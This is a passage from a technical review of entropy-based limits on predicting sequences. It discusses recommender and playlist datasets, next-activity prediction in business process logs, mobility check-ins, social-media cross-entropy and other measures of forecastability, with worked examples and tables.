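Each person in MovieLens rates a film at most once. The match-length estimate for n ratings is therefore log₂ n, as in the exploration sequences, and the floor is 1/n. For people with the average number of ratings, the floor is 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.7% in the three MovieLens datasets. The AOTM playlists also contain almost no repeats, and their average length of about 20 gives a floor of 5%. Ranking the datasets by match length would therefore put AOTM above all three MovieLens datasets, but the best models scored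 lower on AOTM than on any of them.

Sample entropy would be undefined for these records if only identical films counted as a match, because the records contain no such matches. It was designed for numerical measurements, where two values match if they are close enough. Applying that rule to item numbers could make film 100 match film 101, and renumbering the catalogue would change the estimate even if everyone's behaviour stayed the same.

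This might have helped the ranking. If the exercises in a course have consecutive numbers and students work through them in order, their records have low sample entropy. Models can learn the same order from other students' records, even if nobody repeats an exercise. Recalculating the estimates after shuffling the item numbers would show how much of the correlation depends on the numbering.

### What a correlation across datasets can establish

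A high rank correlation shows that the estimates put a particular group of datasets in roughly the right order, which helps someone choose among similar datasets before training anything. It can't show whether the estimates are correct as limits, because halving or squaring every estimate would leave the ranking, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

It also doesn't show that the estimate works within a dataset. An estimate could separate courses from film ratings perfectly without identifying which people rating films are hard to predict. The London phone records gave better evidence on that question because the comparison was between people on the same task.

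A correlation also doesn't show that low entropy caused the high scores. Longer records, for instance, can both improve a model's accuracy and change the entropy estimate. All the scores come from current models. If these models miss the same kind of pattern as the entropy estimator, the same datasets will look hard by both measures, even if a better model could predict some of them easily.

### Choosing training data by predictability

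Xu and colleagues also tested a use of entropy that doesn't require it to be an accurate limit. They tried to predict the last choice of each person in a fixed group, using models trained on the group's earlier choices and extra records from other people. They selected those other people by highest estimated predictability, by lowest, or at random, and used the same amount of extra data in each case.

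Extra records helped most when they came from the most predictable people and least when they came from the least predictable. The advantage was largest with little extra data. The test cases never changed, so the advantage can't be due to predictable people being easier to test on.

Popularity might explain this result, however. In the same study, people who chose popular items had higher estimated predictability, as did more active people. Records full of popular items give a model more examples of the items it will most often have to predict. The experiment didn't compare choosing people by entropy with choosing them by the popularity of their items, which would be easier to calculate.

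### Predicting the next step in a business process

A business log groups events by case, such as one loan application or one support ticket. Each event is an activity, for example "check documents". The activities so far in a case are its prefix, and next-activity prediction means predicting the activity that follows the prefix. A manager who knows a case is probably heading for a delay or a rule violation can step in early.

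Cases in business process logs repeat the same sequences of events far more than shoppers do. Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process*, split five well-known logs into training and test cases. In every log, about 80% or more of the test prefixes also occurred in the training data, and in two logs nearly all did. A good score on such a test is therefore little evidence of how well a model would handle a case unlike those in the training data.

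Repetition also makes it possible to estimate the accuracy ceiling without entropy. For each prefix in the test data, Pfeiffer and colleagues found the activity that most often followed it in those same data. Always predicting that activity gives the highest accuracy on that test that any fixed rule using only the prefix could reach. For a help-desk log, this limit was below 80%, even though nearly every test prefix had occurred in training. The remaining errors occur because different activities follow identical prefixes, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't remove them, though other information about the ticket might.

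On many of the logs, a model that looked only at the last two activities was almost as accurate as a neural network with access to much more information. Bollig and colleagues found the same on five real logs, where tables of which activities followed each short sequence were about as accurate as an LSTM and a transformer.

### Choosing a model by process entropy

If simple models are often good enough, entropy might show when a more complex one is worth using. Zare, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *An Innovative Next Activity Prediction Using Process Entropy and Dynamic Attribute-Wise-Transformer*, propose a rule of this kind. They calculate H₁, the conditional entropy given only the current activity, and divide it by its maximum:

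normalised entropy = H₁ / log₂ C

where C is the number of different activities. For low values they recommend a decision tree, whose rules people can read and check. For high values they recommend their own transformer, which reads the whole case along with details such as a patient's age and laboratory results. They calculated entropy without the test cases and compared seven models on six logs. The last column below adds the Fano ceiling that follows from H₁ and C:

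| Log | C | H₁ | Normalised entropy | Decision tree | Their transformer | Fano ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 16 | 2.01 bits | 0.50 | 50.3% | 64.9% | 71% |
| Hospital, filtered | 64 | 1.88 bits | 0.31 | 67.3% | 74.6% | 80% |
| NASA software | 47 | 1.58 bits | 0.28 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 83% |
| Loan applications | 10 | 0.78 bits | 0.23 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 90% |
| Help desk | 14 | 0.88 bits | 0.23 | 77.4% | 79.5% | 89% |
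| Prepaid travel costs | 29 | 0.93 bits | 0.19 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 90% |

The transformer's advantage over the decision tree was 15 points on the log with the highest entropy, 7 on the next, and less than 3 on the others. This fits the rule, but only two of the logs have high entropy, and both come from hospitals. The advantage on the sepsis log is also smaller when the comparison is with other simple methods. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 57.2% on that log, and an ordinary transformer reached 62.6%.

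Entropy predicted accuracy itself less well. The NASA log has almost twice the entropy of the help-desk log, but the best model was about 10 points more accurate on the NASA log. The rank correlation between normalised entropy and the transformer's errors is 0.77, but about one in twenty random orderings of six logs would give a correlation at least as high.

Both models also beat the Fano ceiling on the NASA and travel logs. This is unlikely to be luck, given thousands of test predictions. The ceiling applies to a forecaster that sees only the current activity, and these models could use more information. On the travel log, an accuracy of 94.4% implies an entropy of at most about 0.59 bits given everything the transformer saw, well below the 0.93 bits in the table.

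The rule has a weakness, because a high H₁ shows that the next activity is hard to predict from the current one, but not whether older events would help. If each activity were picked uniformly at random, H₁ would be at its maximum, yet a transformer would predict no better than a simple model. A large fall in entropy when the forecaster sees more history is a better sign that a complex model will help, provided there are enough data to measure it.

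Dividing by log₂ C can also raise the normalised entropy when the entropy itself falls. The original hospital log had 624 activities and a normalised entropy of 0.236, about the same as the help desk's. Zare and colleagues removed the activities that occurred 400 times or fewer, which left 64 and raised the normalised entropy to 0.313. Multiplied by the maximums, these values give entropies of 2.19 bits before the removal and 1.88 bits after it. The log nevertheless moved from the low group to the high group. The study sets no threshold between the two groups, so 0.28 and 0.31 were placed in different groups only after the models had been compared.

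### A lookup table against language models

Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, tested a method even simpler than a decision tree. Their "argmax" baseline always predicts the activity that most often followed the current one in the training data. They compared it with LSTMs, transformers trained from scratch, and language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The language models received activities as symbols, not as text, and the inputs to all the trained models also included who handled each event and how much time had passed.

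This study calculated conditional entropy given the whole prefix:

| Log | Activity types | Prefixes | Distinct prefixes | Average occurrences | Conditional entropy | Language models more accurate than lookup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI15 | 324 | 201,243 | 168,344 | 1.2 | 0.25 bits | no |
| BPI17 | 63 | 1,100,691 | 246,844 | 4.5 | 0.32 bits | yes |
| BPI12 | 37 | 173,498 | 37,060 | 4.7 | 0.40 bits | yes |
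| Prepaid travel costs | 30 | 15,730 | 940 | 17 | 0.47 bits | no |
| Requests for payment | 18 | 30,153 | 245 | 123 | 0.49 bits | no |
| Travel permits | 52 | 83,620 | 13,134 | 6.4 | 0.58 bits | no |
| BPI19 | 41 | 914,988 | 40,058 | 23 | 0.75 bits | no |

On average, the language models were more accurate than the lookup on only two of the seven logs. The lookup took 1 to 2 seconds to build, while the newer family of language models took between 4 minutes and almost 5 hours to train. Neither larger models nor prior training on ordinary text consistently improved the results.

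Small transformers trained from scratch often beat both the lookup and the language models, so the lookup had not reached the accuracy ceiling in those cases. Accuracy can also hide failures on rare activities. On BPI19, the models had high accuracy but very low macro-F1, a score that weights every activity type equally, however rare it is.

The rule of using simple models for low entropy would have been wrong for BPI17 and BPI12. They have the second- and third-lowest entropies, but they are the two logs on which the language models clearly helped. The entropy values seem to depend heavily on how often prefixes repeat. The three logs with the fewest occurrences per prefix have the three lowest entropies, and the rank correlation between occurrences per prefix and entropy is 0.82 across all seven logs.

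Both studies use the travel-cost log, though the two versions differ slightly in their cases and activities. The entropy of the next activity is 0.93 bits given the current activity and 0.47 bits given the whole prefix. Some of this drop is probably real, since the models in the first study also predicted better than the current activity alone would allow. Some may come from prefixes that occur too few times for a reliable estimate, and the two entropy values aren't enough to separate these effects.

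### BPI15: an entropy of 0.25 bits for a log that no model could predict

BPI15 records building-permit applications in five Dutch municipalities. Its entropy of 0.25 bits is the lowest of the seven logs and, taken at face value, implies a best possible accuracy between 87.5% and 98.4%. Yet Weytjens and Weber call the log intractable for every model they tried. They had expected difficulty because the log has many activities and few repeated prefixes.

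The entropy is low because of the plug-in estimator's usual bias, in an extreme form: each prefix that occurs only once contributes 0 bits.

The 201,243 prefixes include 168,344 distinct ones. If every distinct prefix occurred at least twice, the total would be at least 336,688. The actual total is 135,445 lower, so at least that many prefixes occur exactly once. They account for at least 67% of all the predictions, and each counts as perfectly predictable. The whole 0.25 bits comes from the remaining third or less, where the average is at least 0.76 bits.

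A log of pure noise would look even more predictable. Suppose it had the same 4,411 cases, with about 46 predictions each, and every activity were drawn at random from 324 equally likely types. About 14 cases would share each first activity, and their second activities would nearly always differ, giving an estimate of about 3.8 bits at that point. Only about one case in 25 would share its first two activities with another case. From the third activity on, nearly every prefix would be unique and add nothing to the estimate. The average over the whole log would be about 0.08 bits, even though the true entropy is 8.34 bits and no forecaster could be right more than 0.3% of the time.

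The real log's estimate is higher than this because its cases resemble each other for longer, so there are more repeated prefixes whose uncertainty can be counted. In this range, a higher estimate can therefore indicate more regularity.

Calculating the accuracy limit directly from the prefixes, as Pfeiffer and colleagues did, wouldn't help with this log. The calculation counts at least one correct prediction for each distinct prefix, so the limit for the full log would be at least 168,344/201,243 = 84%, whatever the activities were.

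The models' failure means that the 0.25 bits can't be used to judge the log's difficulty. The true entropy could still be low, since another model or more information about each application might make the next activity easier to predict. An estimate of the entropy given only the current activity would be more reliable, because each activity type occurs about 620 times on average. By the rule of thumb for the plug-in estimator, that is enough for an error below 0.05 bits if no more than about 40 different activities can follow each one. For longer histories, the log loss of a trained model on new cases is safer.

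## Recorded sequences that need outside information or change over time

An entropy estimate from a log of events measures how uncertain the next event is to a forecaster who sees only those events. Someone who can also read an application form, check the clock or see what other people are doing may be much less uncertain. The estimate also applies only to the period the log covers, and the source may behave differently afterwards.

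### Entropy given context

Let X be the next event and Y some outside information, or context, that the forecaster has when making the forecast. The entropy given the context is

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Y provides about X:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))]

It is zero if X and Y are independent and never negative, so context can't raise the true entropy.

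Suppose someone uses a phone app to check in once a day at a random time, always from a café before noon and always from a gym after noon. Half the check-ins come before noon. The sequence of places looks like a series of coin tosses, so its entropy rate is 1 bit per check-in, and the best possible accuracy from the places alone is 50%, however long the record. The two combinations that occur (morning and café, afternoon and gym) each have probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if place and time of day were independent. The mutual information between place (X) and time of day (Y) is therefore 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This leaves H(X|Y) = 0, so a forecaster who knows the hour can always predict the place correctly.

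Context such as the hour improves a prediction only if the forecaster knows it in time. The hour helps predict where a person will check in at six o'clock, but not where their next check-in will be if its time is unknown. Context can also repeat what the history already shows. If the person strictly alternated between a café and a gym, the last place would determine the next, so knowing the hour would not improve the prediction.

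### The hour of the day in check-in records

*Beyond the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility Prediction* (2023) adds contextual information to the usual calculation of the upper limit on how accurately a person's next location can be predicted. According to a review by Xu and colleagues, this lowered the entropy estimates for check-ins in New York and Tokyo, and so raised the upper limits.

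Part of such an increase can come from having too little data. For example, if 200 check-ins are spread at random over 20 places and 24 hours, with no connection between place and hour, the true mutual information is 0. The plug-in estimate is about 1.5 bits, because most combinations occur once or never. Subtracting this estimate from the entropy of the places leaves about 2.8 bits, which Fano's equation converts to a ceiling of 58%, although the best possible accuracy is 5%. Shuffling the hours and recalculating shows how much of the apparent information is due to chance.

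The problem is worse with finer time slots. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* (Poudyal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) divided each person's check-ins among the 168 hours of the week and calculated a ceiling for each hour from how often the person visited each place. For users of the website Weeplaces, the average ceiling varied between 50% and 85% over the day, compared with about 20% for a calculation that didn't include time. People seemed most predictable at four or five in the morning and at weekends.

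Weeplaces has about 485 check-ins per person, or fewer than three per slot. A slot with a single check-in gets a ceiling of 100%, wherever the person goes. Excluding empty slots, someone who never visited the same place twice would have an average ceiling of about 43% in slots that average three check-ins and 77% in slots that average one. Poudyal and colleagues note that shorter windows raise the ceiling, but the effect also makes the hours with the fewest check-ins look the most predictable.

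*REPLAY* (2024) reports the opposite pattern for a trained model that predicts locations from check-ins. The model's predictions scored 15.0% better by day than by night and 41.4% better on weekdays than at weekends. (The score is higher when the model ranks the right place near the top of its list.) *Fundamental structures of dynamic social networks* (2015) also found more new places on Fridays and Saturdays, but it found few different locations at night, because people are easy to locate then if the record includes sleep. People don't check in while they are asleep, so night-time check-ins often come from evenings out.

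### Predicting a person's words from other people's

Other people's records can also serve as outside information. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often, treating each word as an event. Match lengths in a user's own tweets gave an average entropy of about 6.6 bits per word. With a typical vocabulary of 5,000 words, this put the average ceiling on prediction accuracy at 53.8%, according to Xu and colleagues' review. The same entropy is compatible with a best possible accuracy of 1%.

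To see what a contact's tweets reveal about a user, Bagrow and colleagues looked for the user's phrases in the contact's earlier tweets. Suppose the contact wrote "see you at lunch" and the user later writes "see you at noon tomorrow". Starting from each of the user's five words in turn, the shortest runs that the contact hadn't written are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 words long, an average of 2.2. The estimate is

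cross-entropy ≈ log₂(number of words by the contact) / average match length

If the contact had written 26,800 words, about as many as a typical user in the study, an average match length of 2.2 would give a cross-entropy of 6.7 bits. The contact's past text serves as the model in this calculation. For several contacts, the method uses the longest match in any of their texts.

Eight or nine contacts were enough to equal the ceiling from a user's own text. Bagrow and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results for up to 15 contacts and extended it to an unlimited number. As a comparison, they replaced the contacts' tweets with tweets by strangers:

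| Earlier text available | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| User's own | 53.8% |
| Strangers', extrapolated | 51.2% |
| Contacts', extrapolated | 60.8% |
| Contacts' and user's own, extrapolated | 64.0% |

The researchers conclude that contacts' tweets provide 95% of the achievable accuracy (60.8/64.0), so a platform could profile people who have deleted their accounts. By the same calculation, strangers' tweets provide 80%. Most of what contacts' tweets reveal is therefore common to English tweets in general, and knowing who someone's contacts are adds about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

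The method also makes larger groups of contacts look more informative than they are. More text contains longer matches by chance, but the formula for several contacts uses the logarithm of their average text length instead of the total. If 15 contacts each wrote 26,800 words with the same statistics, the matches would be as long as in one text 15 times the length, and the estimate would be about 21% too low. This could explain why contacts seemed to reveal more about users than the users' own past did. The comparison between contacts and strangers is fairer because the bias affects both groups in the same way.

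A forecaster who sees the contacts' text could also exceed this limit, because the method detects copying but misses other kinds of dependence. Suppose one flatmate stays in or goes out at random each evening, and the other does the opposite the next evening. The first flatmate's record determines the second's next move, so the conditional entropy is 0. But swapping the two event types in a random sequence gives another random sequence, so matches between the two records would be no longer than expected by chance, and the cross-entropy estimate would be about 1 bit.

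Cross-entropy detects copying well in simulations. South, Smart and colleagues (2022), in *Information flow estimation*, simulated networks in which accounts either wrote new text or copied each other at known rates. The difference between the cross-entropies in the two directions correlated at 0.86 with the true rates, and at 0.97 after scaling by the values for neighbouring accounts. A version based only on word frequencies correlated at about 0.05.

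### Strangers who visit the same places

Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, applied the same method to check-ins from three services. They compared friends with strangers who had often been at the same place as the person within the same hour. For Weeplaces, the comparison covered 199 people who had at least ten of each:

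| Earlier check-ins available | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Person's own | 47.05% |
| Top friend | 17.43% |
| Top stranger | 12.35% |
| Top three strangers | 19.60% |
| Friends, extrapolated | 44.32% |
| Strangers, extrapolated | 39.79% |

Three strangers' records were slightly more informative than the top friend's. Adding other people's records to the person's own raised the upper limit on predictability by about 10% with ten friends and 14% with ten strangers.

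The ceilings hardly changed when Chen and colleagues chose strangers who had visited the same places as the person up to 12 hours apart, rather than at the same time. The number of places the records had in common mattered more, and its correlation with the ceiling was about 0.67. This suggests that the strangers' records mainly show which places people like this person visit, and in what order.

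Chen and colleagues warn that people who share their locations may also reveal the movements of strangers. This is possible, but it would be harder than the experiment suggests. The researchers used each person's own check-ins to find the strangers who had most often been at the same places, then kept only those whose records were more informative than chance. Someone without that person's check-ins couldn't select strangers this way.

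### When the order of events carries little information

In medical records, pooling many people's histories makes the next event much easier to predict, but the order of events hardly matters. One analysis covered 516,276 patients with an average of 31 diagnosis codes each, from a list of 12,462 possible codes. When it estimated entropy from match lengths within each patient's own history, the average upper limit on prediction accuracy was 29%. Most codes occurred only once per patient, so each history contained little repetition to learn from.

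The researchers then trained a model on pairs of successive codes from many patients and tested it on others. The ceiling rose to 90%, and using longer runs of codes barely raised it further. With 12,462 codes, a 90% ceiling corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 1.8 bits. This implies only that an ideal forecaster would be right at least 28% of the time.

Shuffling the codes within each test patient's history lowered the ceiling by only one percentage point, while exchanging codes between patients lowered it much more. The model was therefore using which diagnoses tend to occur in the same patient, regardless of their order. In the same test on English, however, shuffling the letters within each sentence lowered the ceiling as much as shuffling them across the whole collection.

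Random order limits next-event accuracy even when we know everything else. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient will receive three particular diagnoses in random order. The doctor has a one-in-three chance of guessing the first and a one-in-two chance of guessing the second, and is certain of the third, for an average accuracy of 61%. If the doctor only needs to know which conditions to expect, the order doesn't matter, but uncertainty about it still adds to the entropy.

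The shuffling test can't show whether order matters over longer stretches, because it relies on a model of short runs. The analysis also left out the time between diagnoses, and whether two diagnoses came two days or two years apart could matter a great deal.

### When the source changes

Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, but not which event is likely. It can therefore stay the same while a forecaster's accuracy collapses. Consider an invoice process in which a check leads to approval 95% of the time and to a return 5% of the time. A forecaster learns these probabilities but reserves 1% for event types it has never seen. The table shows what happens if the company reverses its policy, or instead sends 40% of checked invoices to a new second review:

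| | Before | Policy reversed | New step added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 95% | 5% | 57% |
| Returned | 5% | 95% | 3% |
| Second review | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| True entropy | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 1.14 bits |
| Best possible accuracy | 95% | 95% | 57% |
| Old forecaster's accuracy | 95% | 5% | 57% |
| Old forecaster's log loss | 0.30 bits | 4.12 bits | 2.84 bits |

After the reversal, only a forecaster that has learned the new policy can predict the process as well as before. With the new step, even a forecaster that has fully learned the change is right only 57% of the time. An entropy estimate from the old record would be 0.29 bits in both cases.

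Adding the latest events to a long record doesn't help much in detecting a change. With 9,800 events from before the new step and 200 from after it, the pooled entropy is only 0.35 bits. Log loss on recent events alone shows the change much sooner, especially if we compare it with the loss on earlier test data.

Such changes are common in records of people. Poudyal and colleagues mention that COVID-19 lockdowns disrupted people's routines. A lockdown may worsen forecasts based on those old routines, but once a model includes data from the lockdown, people may be easier to predict because they mostly stay at home. Bagrow and colleagues point out that the information contacts provide about someone who leaves a platform can also go out of date, partly because the contacts change their own behaviour.

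A random split into training and test data can hide change over time, because both parts cover the same period. The medical analysis checked for stability by comparing the probabilities of three-code runs between training sets, and 95% of these probabilities differed by less than 18.5%. But the sets came from the same years, and any two shared almost nine tenths of their patients, so they would have looked similar even if medical practice had changed halfway through. Training on earlier events and testing on later ones is a better check for change.

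### Rare events that matter

Suppose 99% of the entries in a machine's log are "normal" and 1% are "failure", and failures occur at random. The entropy is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.081 bits

With two event types, Fano's equation gives an accuracy ceiling of 99%. A forecaster that always predicts "normal" reaches this ceiling but never predicts a failure. The entropy is low because failures are rare, and it doesn't show whether anyone could predict them.

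Suppose a sensor now sounds an alarm before 2% of the entries. Half the alarms come just before a failure, and no failure happens without one. The entropy given whether the alarm sounded is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits, so the sensor removes about three quarters of the uncertainty. The best possible accuracy is still 99%, because the two outcomes are equally likely after an alarm.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Failures predicted (recall) | Correct failure warnings (precision) | Macro-F1 |
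|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 99% | 0% | no warnings | 0.50 |
| "Failure" at a random 1% of steps | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.50 |
| "Failure" after every alarm | 99% | 100% | 50% | 0.83 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the forecaster that misses every failure from the one that predicts them all. Recall distinguishes them, but we also need precision, because a forecaster that always predicted "failure" would have a recall of 100%. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, and it showed the weak results on rare activities in the BPI19 log.

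Log loss also improves, from 0.081 bits when the forecaster always gives failure a probability of 1% to 0.02 bits when the forecaster gives the right probabilities with and without an alarm. The improvement looks tiny next to the 1 bit of a coin toss, so comparing it with the original 0.081 bits is more informative.

Whether to issue a warning depends on the costs. If missing a failure costs 50 times as much as a false warning, a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above 1/51, or about 2%. A forecaster that aims for the highest accuracy would wait until the probability passed 50%.

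## Other measures of difficulty compared with entropy

The entropy rate is the uncertainty that remains after a forecaster has learned everything possible from the past. It doesn't measure how much there was to learn or how quickly forecasts get worse further ahead. Researchers have proposed measures of both, but many apply only to numeric series, such as temperatures or daily sales.

### Predictive information

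Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the information that the past carries about the future. If S(n) is the entropy of a block of n events, then T past events carry this much information about the next T′:

S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

For fair coin tosses, S(n) is n bits, so the result is T + T′ − (T + T′) = 0. For a sequence that repeats one known event, every block has an entropy of 0, so the result is also 0. The two sequences have entropy rates at opposite extremes, but the past doesn't help predict either one, because the coin tosses are independent and the repeated event is already known.

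| Sequence | Entropy rate | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| ABABAB…, first event unknown | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Chain that repeats with probability 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| A million unknown coin tosses, repeated forever | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

Predictive information therefore separates the long cycle from ABABAB…, which the entropy rate cannot do.

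After k events, the lowest expected log loss on the next event is H_k, which exceeds the entropy rate h by H_k − h. The predictive information is also the sum of this excess over all k, so it measures the total extra loss from having to learn the sequence. For the chain, the whole 0.531 bits comes from the first event, while for the long cycle the excess is 1 bit at each of the first million events.

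The growth of the total with the length of the record, N, measures how much learning a source requires. The total can stay finite, as in all the rows above. If the source follows a rule with K unknown parameters, the total grows as (K/2) log₂ N, and the excess log loss at step N is about 0.72K/N bits. For example, a chain with 20 event types and one event of memory has 20 × 19 = 380 unknown probabilities, so the excess falls to 0.05 bits after about 5,500 events. The earlier rule of thumb for the plug-in estimator gives the same number.

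If a fixed number of parameters can't describe the source, the total can grow as a power of N. When the total is proportional to √N, halving the excess takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much when the total grows logarithmically.

Bialek and colleagues demonstrated all three kinds of growth with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, the strength of the link between neighbours never changed. In the second, it changed at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other, and the strengths again changed every 400,000 spins. Block entropy grew in almost a straight line for all three, and the difference appeared only when the straight line was subtracted. The remainder was constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second and grew as a power law for the third.

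Predictive information does not account for the computation needed to make a prediction, however. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed has at most 256 bits of predictive information, far less than the long cycle has, yet no efficient program can learn to predict that output. Epiplexity was designed to take limits on computation into account.

Predictive information is also hard to estimate from short records, because it is a difference between entropies. In the earlier example of 5,000 random events of 20 types, the plug-in entropy estimate with three events of context was 3.8 bits too low, so the past would seem to carry 3.8 bits about the next event when it carries none.

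### Estimating the lowest possible error directly

The accuracy ceiling is one minus the Bayes error rate, so we can estimate it without using entropy. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) divides the methods for doing this into three groups. Some estimate the probability density of each class, some measure how far apart the classes are, and some use the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

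A nearest-neighbour estimate for a sequence starts by listing each recent history with the event that followed it. For each history, we find the most similar one elsewhere in the list and predict the event that followed that one. Let R be the share of these predictions that are wrong. With unlimited data, the Bayes error rate R* is at most R, and Cover and Hart proved that it is at least

R* ≥ ((C − 1)/C) × [1 − √(1 − CR/(C − 1))]

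*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses this bound to test defences against attackers who try to work out which websites someone visits.

For the chain that repeats with probability 0.9, the nearest neighbour is a history with the same last event. The prediction is right if both histories led to a repeat (probability 0.81) or both led to a switch (0.01), so R is 0.18. The formula gives R* ≥ 0.10, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 82% and 90%, and the true ceiling is 90%.

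Once there are many event types, adding more hardly changes this range. If R is 0.75, the accuracy ceiling is between 25% and 50% whether C is a thousand or a million, while the Fano ceiling keeps rising as C grows. That makes the method attractive for large catalogues.

R is hard to estimate without a lot of data. In a short record, the most similar history may not be very similar, which makes R too high and the estimated ceiling too low. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared methods on simulated problems with two classes and numeric features. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class to bring the 95% confidence range below 5%, and 2,500 with only four features. If 1,000 examples per class were also enough for a shop with 10,000 products, the shop would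 need ten million purchases, and each past purchase in the history adds at least one feature.

Comparing events without a numeric order also requires a definition of similarity. One option is to count how many of the most recent events match. With unlimited data, Cover and Hart's result holds for any reasonable definition, but on a real record the choice can change the estimate considerably. *Automatic Feasibility Study* draws on tests with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained neural network produces for each item. Using embeddings for event histories would require first training such a network, which the estimate otherwise avoids.

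### Permutation entropy

Permutation entropy measures how varied the ups and downs of a numeric series are. Take eight weekly counts of disease cases: 2, 4, 7, 9, 6, 3, 5, 8. Each run of three consecutive values has one of six possible orders:

| Values | Order |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7 | low, middle, high |
| 4, 7, 9 | low, middle, high |
| 7, 9, 6 | middle, high, low |
| 9, 6, 3 | high, middle, low |
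| 6, 3, 5 | high, low, middle |
| 3, 5, 8 | low, middle, high |

One order occurs three times and three others occur once each. The entropy of these shares is 1.79 bits, and dividing by the maximum, log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, gives 0.69. A completely random series of eight values would average about 0.8 instead of 1, because six runs are too few to show all six orders equally often. A value of 0.69 is therefore only weak evidence of a pattern.

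Permutation entropy ignores the size of changes, so a low value need not mean accurate forecasts. For example, the running total of a series of dice rolls always rises, so its permutation entropy is 0, even though each roll is still unpredictable. In their review, Xu and colleagues note that one minus the permutation entropy is not an upper limit on accuracy and is useful only for comparisons.

The review describes an influential study in which Scarpino and Petri applied the measure to records of nine infectious diseases in US states. The predictability of weekly measles cases in Texas rose and fell between 1927 and 1965. For all nine diseases, short records looked highly predictable and longer ones less so, and the decline was related to how fast the disease spreads. Short records can look predictable just because many orders haven't occurred yet. Scarpino and Petri corrected for this, so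 this effect may not explain the whole pattern.

### Forecastability at each horizon

In March 2026, two papers proposed measuring predictability separately for each horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. One of them, *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026), defines forecastability as the mutual information between a future value and what the forecaster knows now. This equals the largest possible improvement in expected log loss over a forecaster that uses only overall frequencies. For a forecast one step ahead from the full history, it is the entropy of the overall frequencies minus the entropy rate, so the measure adds new information only at longer horizons.

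One of Catt's examples is a simulated monthly series that depends on both the previous month and the same month a year earlier. Converted to bits, the current value alone gives:

| Months ahead | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 bits |
| 6 | 0.0006 bits |
| 12 | 0.71 bits |
| 24 | 0.36 bits |

Here a forecaster who sees only the current month learns more about the same month next year than about next month. With the full history, the forecaster would have about 0.94 bits of information about next month, because they could also look at the same month a year earlier.

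In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) adds a threshold for deciding which horizons are worth modelling. If a business needs an improvement of at least 0.1 bits and sees only the current value, it would model one month and twelve months ahead but not six, where no method could gain more than 0.0006 bits. This conclusion is exact only when the probabilities are known, because mutual information estimated from a short record can be too high.

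### Measures based on waves

Any numeric series can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Spectral predictability measures how concentrated the series' power is in a few of them. It takes the entropy of the frequencies' shares of the power, divides it by the maximum possible entropy, and subtracts the result from 1. If two of 64 frequencies have half the power each, the entropy is 1 bit out of a possible 6, so the score is 0.83. A random series spreads its power over all frequencies and scores near 0.

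*Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025) combines the spectral score with the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly similar situations diverge. Estimating the exponent involves finding two moments with nearly the same recent values and tracking the distance between the values that follow. If the distance doubles at every step, the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers treat a spectral score below 0.2 or an exponent above 1 as a sign that forecasting will be difficult.

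Both measures were tested on retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition. The correlation with forecast error had a magnitude of about 0.9, but it was calculated across levels of aggregation, from single products to total sales. Random differences between products partly cancel in a total, so totals are usually easier to forecast anyway. The test doesn't show that either measure can identify the products that are hard to forecast.

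Spectral predictability was stable with 100 time steps, while the Lyapunov exponent needs at least 100 time steps for each past value used to describe a situation. When more than 80% of the values were zero, the exponent could falsely indicate a stable series, which is a problem for sales data on products that rarely sell.

In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026; first version September 2025) calculate how much of a future stretch of a series a fixed linear rule could explain from the stretch before it. The resulting error estimate typically correlated at about 0.8 or higher with the errors of five forecasting models. It also showed that difficulty changes over time within a single series. However, the calculation uses the future values, so it can explain errors afterwards but can't predict them.

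A model's error can also be lower than the estimate. On one set of electricity transformer readings, the estimate was 0.51, while all five models had errors of 0.43 or less. Models can use nonlinear patterns and what they learned from other stretches, which this calculation leaves out.

### Do similar pasts have similar futures?

Shu and Lampos published a measure called MAPS in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series* (October 2026). MAPS cuts the data into windows, finds the windows with the most similar pasts, and checks whether the values that followed moved in similar directions. The score is near 1 if they did and near 0 if they moved in unrelated directions.

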